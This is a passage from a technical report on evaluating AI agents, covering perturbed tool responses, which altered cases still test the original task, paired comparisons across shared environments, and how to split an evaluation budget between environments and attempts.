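Seeds chosen for variety are not a random sample. Hu and colleagues repeatedly pick the combination of generator, seed and size that adds the most new pairs of features to their collection. This is a sensible way to assemble training material, but it gives rare combinations more weight than random draws would. The upper bound from counting environments is valid only if the draws are independent, so an evaluator who wants to use it should take seeds in a fixed order, such as 1 to 30, and replace only those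 that fail a validity check.

Published results for Tev also suggest that repeated attempts in the same environment may add little information. On a sample of 92 environments, Gemini 3.6 Flash had a pass@1 of 29% and a pass@8 of 40%. Applying the beta-binomial model used earlier for SWE-bench Verified to these results gives a correlation of about 0.8 between attempts in the same environment. This correlation combines differences between subject areas, generators and seeds, and separating them would require several seeds from each generator and several attempts at each seed. Making new environments would add little time to such a test, because each takes about 30 seconds of processor time, while Gemini's attempts took a median of 12 minutes.

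## Perturbed tool responses

A generator fixes an environment's details before an attempt starts. The harness can also change what the agent sees during the attempt, because every tool response passes through it. To *perturb* a response, the harness runs the tool as usual, alters the text that comes back, and adds the altered text to the agent's history. This differs from sticky actions, which alter the inputs a program sends to a game. Perturbing responses requires no new container, so an evaluator can do it with an existing benchmark.

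### Four kinds of change

A perturbation may change only the form of a response, such as its field names, its date format or the order of its results. It may add irrelevant content, or replace the response with an error or a delay. It may also remove information or make it false. Suppose the agent in the pipeline task looks up its colleague's report and the ticket system returns this:

```
{"ticket_id": 4471,
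 "title": "Wrong totals in sales table",
 "opened": "2026-03-04",
 "report": "Totals too low since the library update of 3 March.
            The table should show net sales."}
```

The table gives one altered version of each kind.

| Kind of change | What the agent receives | What the agent must do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Form only | The same facts, with "ticketId" for "ticket_id", "March 4, 2026" as the opening date, and an extra outer layer called "data" | Find the facts under the new names and use those names in later calls |
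| Irrelevant content | The original ticket and nine comments about a broken printer | Pick out the report and ignore the printer |
| Fault | A time-out error on the first call and the original ticket on the second | Call again, or diagnose the fault without the ticket |
| False information | The original ticket, but with 3 February as the date of the update | Compare the date with the installation log in the container and trust the log |

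The necessary repair is the same in all four versions, and the scorer expects the same summary table.

### Which changes leave the task the same

*What Counts as the Same Task?* (Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues, 2026) uses four checks to decide whether an altered case still tests the original task. The case must be well-formed, the evaluation must allow that kind of edit, the facts and outcome that define the task must be unchanged, and at least one accepted way of reaching that outcome must remain. In the paper's example, an agent has to pay an invoice to payee A. Adding a note to the invoice that tells the agent to pay B leaves the task unchanged, because A is still the correct payee. Replacing A with B in the trusted record creates a different task. Disabling the usual payment route leaves the task the same if an approved backup route still works.

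By these checks, changing the form of a response leaves the task the same only if the response keeps all its information. If the harness rewrote the ticket's opening date as 03/04/2026, an agent could read it as either 4 March or 3 April. Adding irrelevant content also leaves the task the same, unless it hides something the agent needs. For example, a harness that cuts the middle out of long outputs might remove the colleague's report once nine comments surround it.

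Faults don't change the task itself if a second call or another route works. They still use up turns, which makes the task harder for an agent with a tight turn limit.

False or missing information is acceptable only if the agent can find the truth elsewhere. The wrong update date is acceptable because the installation log has the right one. If the harness instead changed "net sales" to "gross sales", an agent that followed the ticket would build exactly the table its colleague requested, and the scorer would reject it. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) describes a similar customer service case, in which swapping an order's status for another valid value changes which actions the policy permits. Such a change creates a new task, so it needs a new answer key.

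Similarity between the original and altered text is a poor substitute for these checks. Shahriyar and colleagues tested filters that accept an edit if a language model's numerical representation of the text changes only slightly. The filters accepted 75% to 100% of edits that changed the task, such as replacing the payee, and rejected 24% to 45% of added notes that left the task unchanged. A note adds whole sentences, so it alters the text more than a new payee's name does.

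A perturbation that passes all four checks may still lower the agent's success rate. This is acceptable as long as the evaluator gives the harder conditions no more weight than they have in the population.

### Results for changes of form

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that most agents it tested coped well with new field names and date formats. The tests ran 15 models on 165 GAIA questions and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, excluding 24 others in which an earlier study had found errors. For τ-bench, their harness changed "flight_number" to "flightNumber", "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM" and "confirmed" to "CONFIRMED", and wrapped each response in an extra layer. It also renamed the parameters that agents use in their calls, then translated them back before running the tool.

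Rabanser and colleagues divided each agent's success rate with these changes by its success rate without them, and for most models the ratio was close to 1. They cap the ratio at 1, so a change that made tasks easier would look the same as one with no effect. An evaluator who wants variants of equal average difficulty needs the uncapped ratio. On GAIA, the changes also affected the questions, for instance by adding "Please" and "Thank you", so that result doesn't isolate the effect of changed tool responses.

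Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) report much lower scores in *ToolRobustBench*. They gave seven models short tasks that need a single tool call, using 16 simulated tools with fixed outputs. In the part on tool output, the model makes its call, receives an altered response, and must recover the result the original response contained. The table combines light, medium and heavy versions of each change.

| Change to what the tool returns | Average success |
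|---|---|
| None | 97.9% |
| Renamed, reordered or rearranged fields | 46.0% |
| Missing evidence | 14.2% |
| False values or competing answers | about 61% |
| Faults and unclear error reports | 68.8% |

The 61% is not a published figure, but follows from the average for all altered outputs, 45.5%, and the two rows above it.

Rearranging a response thus hurt performance more than adding false values or rival answers, which is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect ratios on τ-bench. Scoring may explain part of the difference. A τ-bench agent succeeds if the database ends in the right state, regardless of the names the agent saw. Zheng and colleagues require the model to return the expected result, and they list invalid formats among the failures they expect from rearranged fields. A model that understood the response but kept the new field names in its result might therefore fail.

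Human reviewers agreed with the automatic scorer about success in 89.5% of 86 comparable records. But they checked only ten records for each type of change, too few to rule out a scoring problem with this one. The tasks also differ, since an agent in τ-bench can look something up again, while these models have to answer from one altered response.

### Faults that agents can see and faults they can't

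Rabanser and colleagues also found that most models' success rates hardly fell when tools returned errors. Their harness started a fault on 20% of calls, usually a time-out or a server error. In their published pseudocode, however, the harness then retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail, which happens on about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). An agent that makes ten calls therefore has a 19% chance of seeing a fault, compared with 89% without the retries. The result is good evidence that agents tolerate rare faults, but it doesn't show that they would cope with a service that fails on 20% of calls.

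In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), six models attempted 24 multi-step tasks with simulated tools, and each affected attempt had exactly one inserted fault. Some faults produced an explicit error (a time-out, an unavailable tool or a rejected parameter name). Another type silently changed the response, for instance by moving a number by 20% to 60%. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of attempts with an explicit error but only 58.8% with a silent change. They also reported problems in 26.8% of attempts without an inserted fault, partly because the tools produce some errors of their own.

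To measure recovery, Kraishan checked whether an attempt with a fault ended in the same state as a fault-free attempt by the same model. Two fault-free attempts matched only 63.3% of the time. The match rate fell clearly, to 39.9%, when a tool was unavailable, but with the other three faults it stayed within the ordinary variation between attempts. An evaluator who ran each task once with a fault and once without would have attributed many random differences to the fault.

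### Missing and false information

The missing-evidence result from Zheng and colleagues, 14.2%, combines hard tasks with impossible ones. Annotators judged whether a person could recover the answer from what remained in 60 of the altered responses. They judged it at least partly recoverable in all 20 light cases, 14 of 20 medium cases and 7 of 20 heavy cases. In the other 13 heavy cases, the answer was gone. Failing one of those cases is not evidence about the model's ability, and the case fails the fourth check of Shahriyar and colleagues unless the agent can get the answer some other way.

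One remedy is to let the agent ask for what is missing. When *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) removes information, a simulated user supplies it on request. The original answer stays correct, but the task now also tests whether the agent notices the gap and asks.

Their experiment covers 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which has banking, consulting and law work, and 25 from Toolathlon, which has tasks in everyday software. They created 12 altered versions of each task by making information missing, redundant or incorrect in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions. Ten models each attempted every version once. Average scores fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents (a 21.8% relative drop) and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon (a 26.4% relative drop).

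These losses are only indirect evidence about perturbed tool responses. Three of the four places changed do not involve tools, and the changes to tools affect their descriptions rather than their live output. The percentages for single models can also shift a lot with the result of one task. GLM-5.2 lost 55.6% on Toolathlon, but it had solved only four of the 25 unaltered tasks. If it had solved three, its loss would have been about 41%.

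Xu and colleagues found that, for one model, Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered the success rate by 21.1 percentage points, while removing a tool lowered it by only 5.3. They suggest that a false description does more harm because it causes no error message. This agrees with Kraishan's result, but the numbers are small, with a net loss of four successes in 19 attempts after rewriting and one in 19 after removal.

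Xu and colleagues also read all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the original task but failed an altered version. In 27 cases, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and it did not suspect altered input in any of the 30. They read only failures, so the sample excludes attempts in which the agent noticed the problem and recovered.

### Web pages with new rules

For an agent that uses a browser, the page is the tool response. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built ten websites with 149 tasks and ran eight models on every task under seven settings. Some settings alter the page, and others alter what happens when the agent clicks. The score is the share of checkpoints passed. Because it gives credit for partial progress, it is higher than the share of tasks completed would be.

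| Setting | Checkpoints passed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pages | 53.9% | 62 |
| Noise: decoy elements and broken-up text in the page's code | 49.8% | 64 |
| Changed text sizes, angles and positions | 45.8% | 64 |
| Clicks and typing fail 35% of the time | 46.1% | 67 |
| Pop-up windows interrupt the task | 43.0% | 73 |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page announces it | 31.3% | 87 |
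| Some buttons need a double click, without notice | 26.2% | 91 |

The paper's text gives 54.3% for clean pages, but the eight models' published scores average 53.9%. The noise was moderate, so its small effect doesn't show that heavier noise would be harmless.

The silent double-click rule roughly halved the score. Scores fell by about 23 points even when the page displayed the rule, and by only 5 more when it didn't, so agents apparently had trouble acting on the rule even when they could read it. The limit of 100 steps per attempt may also have lowered scores. Attempts under the silent rule averaged 91 steps, so many probably ran out.

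Graduate students completed every task in every setting, taking 7.0 steps on clean pages and 7.7 under the silent rule. Their results show that the tasks remain solvable, but the tasks became much harder for these models with 100 steps. Bai and colleagues conclude instead that the perturbations do not fundamentally make the tasks harder. An evaluator interested in ordinary shopping sites would give the double-click setting very little weight, because a single click works on almost all such sites.

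### Making perturbations usable

The harness can derive each perturbation from the environment seed by hashing the seed with the tool's name and the record's number, as CostBench does for its prices. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes software that offers 68 kinds of text change, applies exactly one per request, and gives the same output wherever it runs. Tran also measures how well each kind preserves the text's meaning.

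How often the harness makes its random draws also matters. If every call has its own random chance of a fault, thirty attempts in one environment will encounter different faults. Like the model's sampling, these faults add variation between attempts but don't change the environment. To vary the environment, the evaluator can draw the service's reliability once per environment, so that the ticket system never fails in some environments and fails on a fifth of calls in others.

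Responses within an attempt should be consistent. If a search returns a field called "ticketId", the next tool must accept that name. If a ticket says it was updated on 3 February, it should show the same date when the agent reopens it, unless the evaluator wants to imitate a brief glitch. Kraishan's silent changes affected one response and left the underlying state alone, so an agent could discover them by repeating the call. An outdated cache would return the same wrong value each time, so the agent would need a different source to find the mistake.

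The scorer must judge the true state of the environment rather than the altered responses, and it must accept every correct way of using the altered tools. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) measures how often a model chooses the right action but writes the call in the wrong format, by rerunning the attempts with such calls accepted. These failures were common for older models when tools had been renamed or regrouped, and almost absent for several newer ones. Whether they should count depends on what the evaluation is meant to show. A company whose real tools reject the old names would count them, but an evaluator testing whether the agent can repair a pipeline might not.

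Running the reference solution in the altered environment is a useful check, but it can fail when the task is still solvable or succeed when the task has changed. Shahriyar and colleagues built 96 test cases small enough for a computer to search every possible solution. In 32 of them, the reference solution failed although another approved route still completed the task. In 16 others, it succeeded although the definition of success had changed. An evaluator should therefore update any renamed parameters in the reference solution before running it, try a second route if it fails, and confirm that the facts defining the task are unchanged.

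The software that changes the tool responses must be tested too. Before collecting data, Kraishan confirmed on every task that each type of fault occurred exactly once, that the fault-free condition had no inserted faults, and that silent changes did not affect the environment's state.

### From robustness to independent evidence

The experiments above measure robustness by comparing results with and without a disturbance. They were not designed to make repeated attempts less correlated, and a robustness score does not measure how an agent would perform across the environments an evaluator cares about. The evaluator can use the same attempts to estimate both robustness and performance across those environments if the perturbations represent them and the analysis treats each perturbation as a separate environment.

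In an invented example, an agent's success in the pipeline task depends on how the ticket system responds. A robustness benchmark tests five kinds of response equally often, but some are more common than others in the companies where the agent will work.

| Ticket response | Success rate | Share in the benchmark | Share in the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Different format | 40% | 20% | 25% |
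| Irrelevant comments | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Time-out | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| False date | 5% | 20% | 1% |

The average success rate is 27% in the benchmark and about 38% in the companies. The correlation between attempts in the same environment, ρ, is about 0.09 with the benchmark's shares and 0.014 with the companies'. Thirty attempts with one randomly drawn kind of response therefore count as about 8 independent attempts with the benchmark's shares and 21 with the companies'. An evaluator who used the benchmark's shares would underestimate the agent's success rate in the companies and overestimate the effect of the environment.

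The evaluator can correct the average without repeating the experiment by weighting the five success rates according to the companies' shares. Comparing the rates with each other still measures robustness, but weighting cannot account for a condition that the benchmark left out.

It also requires knowing how common each condition is. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) links several kinds of failure to problems that programmers have reported, such as tools that return success without doing anything. Such reports show that a condition occurs, but not how often. A company's own records of tool calls would be a better source.

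Perturbations can also occur together. When Zheng and colleagues combined selected pairs at medium strength, success averaged 44.8%, compared with 62.1% with only the more harmful perturbation in each pair. As with the combined insertions in Evolve-CTF, separate tests did not predict the joint effect. If real ticket systems are often both slow and full of irrelevant comments, the evaluator has to sample such combinations too.

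In the analysis, attempts that share a task and a drawn perturbation belong to one environment. Attempts in which the perturbation never took effect should usually stay in the analysis. Kraishan excluded 226 of 1,920 attempts because the planned fault never occurred, often because the agent had not called the affected tool. Excluding them makes sense for studying how agents react to faults, but it would bias an agent's average success rate, because the agent may succeed by avoiding an unreliable tool.

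Perturbed tool responses, like generated environments, make attempts differ only in the details that are changed. Thirty attempts that each receive a different ticket response still all depend on the same package mirror.

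## When to hold the environment fixed and when to vary it

Evaluators can vary the environment with generators and perturbed tool responses, but many researchers treat that variation as an error to remove. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, uses deterministic simulated websites and gives each task one fixed seed that determines all the data on them.

### The case for a fixed environment

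Suppose one model scores 62 on an agent benchmark and another scores 58. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that this difference is evidence about the models only if everything else was the same, including the agent program, environment, scorer and budget. Otherwise a change in the environment, such as those that affected BrowseComp's live web pages, could be a *confounder* that explains the difference in scores.

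Long tasks make the argument stronger. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that buys supplies in six steps, from finding suppliers to checking the delivery. If the platform responds correctly at each step with probability δ, independently of the other steps, and the agent never retries, its chance of success is at most δ^6. This limit is 53% when δ is 0.9 and 26% when δ is 0.8.

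Such faults also make differences between agents harder to detect. If two agents would complete 90% and 70% of these purchases on a perfect platform, a δ of 0.9 would lower their success rates to about 48% and 37%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 11. An evaluator would then need almost six times as many attempts to detect it.

A fixed environment also helps engineers debug an agent. They can restart a failed attempt from the same snapshot and check whether a change to the agent program prevents the failure. A company that tests every new version of its agent in the same container can notice when an update breaks something that used to work.

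These are good reasons to give competing agents the same conditions, but they don't show that one set of conditions is enough. Ding and Wang define δ by whether the platform's responses are correct, and they point out that an environment can repeat the same wrong response forever. Such an environment is perfectly repeatable, but its δ is zero. The outdated page in the pipeline task is repeatable in this way. Ding and Wang are also writing mainly about the platforms where agents will work, which they want companies to make more predictable. Until companies do, an evaluator who wants to know how agents perform on those platforms has to include the platforms' variation.

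For Zhu and colleagues too, a test under shared conditions supports only the claim that one model beats another under those conditions. They recommend a separate test, across conditions the evaluator lists in advance, to find out whether the result holds elsewhere.

A repeatable evaluation can still use many environments. *NetForge RL* (2026), a simulator for defending computer networks, derives every random event and log timestamp from a seed, so an evaluator can test two agents in identical environments across many seeds.

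### Comparing two agents in shared environments

Suppose agents A and B each make one attempt in each of *r* environments. Let σ_A² and σ_B² be the variances of their outcomes, and let κ be the *between-agent correlation*, the correlation of the two agents' outcomes when both run in the same environments. The variance of the difference between their success rates is

(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2κσ_Aσ_B)/*r*.

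If each agent had its own *r* environments, their outcomes would be uncorrelated and the last term would disappear. When both variances equal σ², the formula gives 2σ²(1 − κ)/*r* for shared environments and 2σ²/*r* for separate ones. Matching the precision of *r* shared environments therefore takes

*r*/(1 − κ)

separate environments for each agent. If κ is 0.6, 20 shared environments are worth 50 separate ones per agent, so 40 attempts in total do the work of 100. A hard environment lowers both agents' results, and subtracting one result from the other cancels much of that effect.

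The gain depends on how strongly the environments affect both agents. If the environment is the only link between their attempts, κ can't exceed √(ρ_Aρ_B), where ρ_A and ρ_B are the correlations between each agent's own attempts in one environment. In the pipeline example, agent A succeeds 30% of the time when the mirror has the necessary package and never without it. Suppose agent B succeeds 50% of the time with the package and never without it. Then ρ_A is 0.146, ρ_B is 0.286 and κ is only 0.20, so 20 shared environments give as precise a comparison as 25 separate ones.

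Repeated attempts increase the gain. Let *d*_E be the difference between the agents' success probabilities in environment *E*, and let *W*_A and *W*_B be their within-environment variances. With *K* shared environments and *m* attempts by each agent in each one, the variance of the overall difference is

Var(*d*_E)/*K* + (*W*_A + *W*_B)/(*Km*).

More attempts per environment reduce the random noise in the second term, but not the part of the variance that sharing environments reduces. If agents A and B each make ten attempts per environment, testing them on the same environments gives as precise a comparison as testing them on nearly three times as many separate ones. With single attempts, the figure is 1.25 times.

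Sharma (2025) warns in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* that pairing makes a comparison less precise when the agents' results are negatively correlated. Suppose half of the pipeline environments have an old library version and half have a new one. Agent A knows the old version and succeeds 60% of the time with it and 20% with the new one, while agent B succeeds 20% of the time with the old version and 60% with the new one. Then κ is about −0.17, and 20 shared environments give only as precise a comparison as 17 separate environments for each agent. The paired results are still useful because they show that the agents do well in different environments.

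Two attempts by the same agent are a special case, in which κ equals ρ. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) studies this case in the training of tool-using agents, where a training program compares several attempts at one task. Giving the attempts the same random faults correlates them, which reduces the variance of the difference between two attempts by the fraction ρ. Sakib adds that this also makes an estimate of an average, such as a success rate, less precise, and the formula for the effective sample size gives the size of the loss.

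Two agents with the same seed may not face the same random events. If the harness draws faults from one sequence, an extra call by one agent changes which faults its later calls receive. CostBench avoids this by hashing names, and Sakib's simulator does so by deriving each fault from the tool, the record and the number of times the agent has made that request. The simulator ignores free text, so rewording a request doesn't change the fault. The agents' experiences can still differ, because the effect of an outage or a rate limit depends on what each agent has already done.

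### An economic simulation with shared seeds

Sharma measured the gain from pairing in a simulated economy with 100 households and a government that learns its tax policy by trial and error. In one version, the government could also pay every household a basic income. Sharma ran both versions with the same 22 seeds and calculated each confidence interval twice, once from the differences within each seed and once as if all the runs were independent.

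The table compares the widths of the two intervals for several outcomes. Its last column, calculated for this report, gives the ratio that the formula above predicts, 1/√(1 − κ).

| Outcome | Government's goal | κ | Width without pairing ÷ width with pairing | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person | Output and equality | 0.993 | 10.1 | 12.0 |
| Wealth inequality | Output and equality | 0.963 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
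| Output per person | Output | 0.917 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Wealth inequality | Output | 0.681 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Pairing changed one of the conclusions about inequality. When the government pursued both output and equality, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by an estimated 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paired interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027, while the unpaired interval ran from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

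Language-model agents will probably have lower correlations than Sharma found. Sharma's seeds controlled the starting conditions, the random events and the learning process, and each outcome was an average over a long period. An environment seed does not control the model's sampling, and a single attempt produces only a pass or a fail. Sharma also studied only one simulator and one change of policy. Sharma recommends pairing mainly where seeds control the largest sources of variation.

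### A precise comparison in too few environments

Running both agents in the same environments makes the comparison more precise, but the result may not hold in environments that neither agent has tried. Suppose agent A follows the documentation page in the pipeline task and succeeds 80% of the time when the page is current but 10% when it is outdated. Agent B reads the source code and succeeds 50% of the time with either page. In a container with a current page, agent A leads by 30 points. If half of all environments have an outdated page, agent B leads by 5 points on average. A thousand attempts by each agent in the first container would show clearly that agent A is better there, but would still rank the agents in the wrong order for the whole population of environments.

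*WorkWorlds* (2026) shows that changing the environment can change the gaps between real agents' scores. The experimenters built a simulated company before writing any tasks, then ran three agents on the same eight tasks in two kinds of environment. The pass rate rose from 68.0% in the company's existing environment to 76.7% in environments that experts had selected for the tasks, because the agents found the necessary evidence more often. The three agents gained by different amounts, which changed the gaps between them. Even switching from one expert's environments to the other's changed the pass rate by 6.6 points. Eight tasks are too few to show how large such effects usually are, but the experiment supports the paper's advice to report how a benchmark's builders selected its materials and, if possible, to repeat the test with a different builder.

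### Dividing a budget between environments and attempts

An evaluator who wants to estimate one agent's success rate has to decide how many environments to build and how many attempts to run in each. Let an environment cost *c*_E and an attempt cost *c*_A. With *K* environments and *m* attempts in each, the total cost is

*B* = *K*(*c*_E + *mc*_A).

The variance of the success rate is [*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*] × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*], which is the earlier formula in a different form. Replacing *K* with *B*/(*c*_E + *mc*_A) gives

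[*p*(1 − *p*)/*B*] × (*c*_E + *mc*_A) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*].

Multiplying out the last two factors produces four terms, and only two of them depend on *m*: *mc*_Aρ, which grows with *m*, and *c*_E(1 − ρ)/*m*, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of attempts per environment is

*m* = √[(*c*_E/*c*_A) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

Suppose an environment costs as much as four attempts, ρ is 0.2 and the budget equals the cost of 80 attempts. The formula gives *m* = √(4 × 4) = 4 attempts per environment. An environment and its four attempts together cost as much as eight attempts, so the budget covers ten environments. The table compares this choice with others that use the same budget.

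| Environments | Attempts in each | Total attempts | Equivalent independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 76 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 36 | 72 | 9 |
| 5 | 12 | 60 | 18.8 |
| 8 | 6 | 48 | 24 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 25 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

Forty attempts in ten environments give more than five times as much information as 76 attempts in one. The exact split matters less near the best design, where eight environments with six attempts each do almost as well as ten with four, so a wrong guess about ρ loses little information. If the evaluator plans for ρ = 0.2 and the true value is 0.05 or 0.5, four attempts per environment still give about nine-tenths of the information that the best design would.

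If environments cost almost nothing, as when a program generates containers in seconds, the best number by the formula is one attempt per environment. Mustahsan and colleagues give the same rule for benchmark questions. If an engineer has to build each environment by hand and each one costs as much as 100 attempts, the best number at a ρ of 0.2 is 20 attempts per environment.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the same formula for programming problems and apply it to measured results. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems, with two different prompts. The correlation between runs on the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, so even unlimited repetition would narrow a typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. Repeats become worthwhile when adding a new problem takes more than about 3.5 times the resources of one run, and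 five runs per problem are best when it takes about 88 times as much. These models wrote each program in one reply, without tools, and the correlations describe differences between problems, so the figures can't be used as estimates for agents in different environments.

Measuring the correlation requires some repeated runs. The method in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore uses part of a fixed budget for them, and Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem.

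The best design for testing a capability that the evaluator expects to be absent differs from the best design for estimating a success rate. If every attempt fails, only adding environments lowers the upper bound on the success rate, so 16 environments with one attempt each (a bound of 17%) would be better than ten with four attempts each (26%).

### Many environments, each one stored

An evaluator can get the benefits of both approaches by building many environments and giving every agent the same ones:

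1. Define the population of environments, and choose the seeds before seeing any results.
2. Build one environment from each seed, and store its image together with the generator's code and the settings for any perturbations.
3. Run every agent *m* times in every stored environment, with a new sampling seed for each attempt.
4. Record which environment each result came from.

Each environment stays fixed across agents, which makes the comparison fair and lets an engineer replay any failure. Using several different environments makes the results apply beyond a single container.

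Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose a similar combination in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. They reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures and judged that seven had failed because the task was broken. Five of these came from a benchmark on the live web, where agents met dead search engines and tests meant to block bots. The other two came from OSWorld, a desktop benchmark in which one task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. Both live and stored environments can therefore make a task impossible, but the missing battery will cause a failure on every attempt.

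Dong and colleagues want benchmarks to first fix and publish the operating system image, application versions and agent software, and to support exact replay. They then suggest adding seeded variation, such as network delays, small interface changes and late updates. They did not test this proposal experimentally, so the evidence for it comes from the statistical argument and from the separate experiments on generated environments and perturbed responses.

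*Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with language models, has a protocol of this kind. The protocol gives every method the same 300 environment seeds and runs each method that uses a language model three times per seed, with different sampling seeds. The main published results use only 40 environment seeds and one sampling seed, which, according to the paper, widens their confidence intervals.

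Comparing two agents usually calls for more attempts per environment than estimating one agent's success rate. Both agents use each environment, so they share the cost of building it, and the best number of attempts for each agent is

*m* = √[(*c*_E/2*c*_A) × (*W*_A + *W*_B)/Var(*d*_E)].

In the pipeline example with agents A and B, if an environment takes the same resources as four attempts, this comes to about eight attempts by each agent. Estimating agent A's success rate alone would take about five. The comparison needs more because subtracting one agent's results from the other's removes most of the variation between environments, so a larger share of the remaining error comes from the attempts themselves.

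An evaluator who adds environments from new private seeds in each round of testing can also run an older agent in them to check whether the new set is harder.

### The dispute over standardized animal experiments

Animal researchers have long argued about the same choice. Laboratories traditionally standardize their animals, housing and procedures. *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* explains that this reduces variation within an experiment, so researchers can detect an effect with fewer animals. *Reducing versus Embracing Variation as Strategies for Reproducibility* adds that standardization was meant to remove confounders and make results easier to compare across institutes.

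Crabbe and colleagues tested how well this works by running the same behavioral tests on several strains of mice in three laboratories. According to *Can animal data predict human outcome?*, they had the mice shipped on the same day from the same supplier, and the experimenters wore the same kind of gloves. The laboratories still got different results. *The Snark was a Boojum* reports that measures of general movement agreed well, but for some others, such as measures of anxiety, even the direction of the difference between strains changed from one laboratory to another. An evaluator would see the same pattern if agent A beat agent B in one container and lost to it in the next.

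In 2009, Richter, Garner and Würbel regrouped mice from an existing study into more varied groups to examine whether strict standardization helps reproducibility. Critics of the practice now speak of a "standardization fallacy". *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples* sets out their main argument, that standardization makes the animals more alike and the results more specific to the conditions of one study. *Heterogenising study samples across testing time improves reproducibility of behavioural data* supports a simple remedy, testing the animals at different times instead of all at once.

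Defenders of standardization are right that mixed conditions add noise that can hide a real effect. Comparing the treatments within each set of conditions removes much of this noise, just as running two agents in each environment does. *A multi-batch design to deliver robust estimates of efficacy* applies this idea to tumor research by dividing an experiment into several batches, aiming to use fewer animals.

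Animal laboratories can't copy each other's conditions exactly, so when two of them agree, their result has held up under somewhat different conditions. Evaluators, however, can copy a software container exactly, and if two of them use the same one, their agreement confirms the result only for that container.

### Analyzing and reporting by environment

The analysis should treat the environment, not the attempt, as the unit of observation. In an invented example, agents A and B each make four attempts in each of ten environments. The table gives the number of successes.

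| Environment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Agent B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| B minus A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Agent A's success rate is 27.5%. To find its standard error for the whole population, the evaluator calculates the success rate in each environment, then divides the standard deviation of the ten rates by √10. The result is 8.7 points, compared with 7.1 if all 40 attempts were independent. Agent B leads by 15 points, and the same calculation on the ten differences between the agents' rates gives a standard error of 5.5 points, compared with 10.5 if all 80 attempts were independent. The 95% interval for the lead runs from about 2.5 to 27.5 points, compared with −6 to 36 if the attempts were independent. Treating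 the attempts as independent therefore understates the standard error of A's success rate but overstates that of B's lead.

In their programming results, Zhou and colleagues found that intervals treating all runs as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about the 99 problems tested. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs on their leaderboard were too close to separate.

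For more complicated designs, an evaluator can use a *bootstrap*, the kind of resampling that Rupawalla applied to banking tasks. In the example, the evaluator draws ten environments at random from the ten tested, allowing repeats, keeps all the attempts by both agents in each one, and calculates the difference between the agents. The evaluator repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses this method to compare learning programs that share 50 seeds, resampling the seeds 50,000 times.

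Resampling single attempts would wrongly treat them as independent. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) calculates that, in an experiment with several training seeds, *K* environments per seed and *N* attempts per environment, this makes the variance from the training seeds look *KN* times too small. Likewise, if several environments come from each of several generators, the evaluator should resample the generators first.

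A bootstrap can't make up for having too few environments. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) resamples three training seeds and warns that the resulting intervals are only approximate. Three seeds allow only ten different combinations, no matter how many resamples are drawn. When no attempt succeeds, the bound on the success rate should be calculated from the number of environments instead.

Evaluators should report the number of environments and the number of attempts in each. For agent A, they could write that 11 of 40 attempts succeeded, with four attempts in each of ten environments, and that the 95% interval for new environments from the same source is 8% to 47%. They should also identify the generator's version and seeds, explain how they chose the range of conditions, and publish the results for each environment. Readers can then estimate ρ and κ, or recalculate the average for a population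 in which some conditions are more common.
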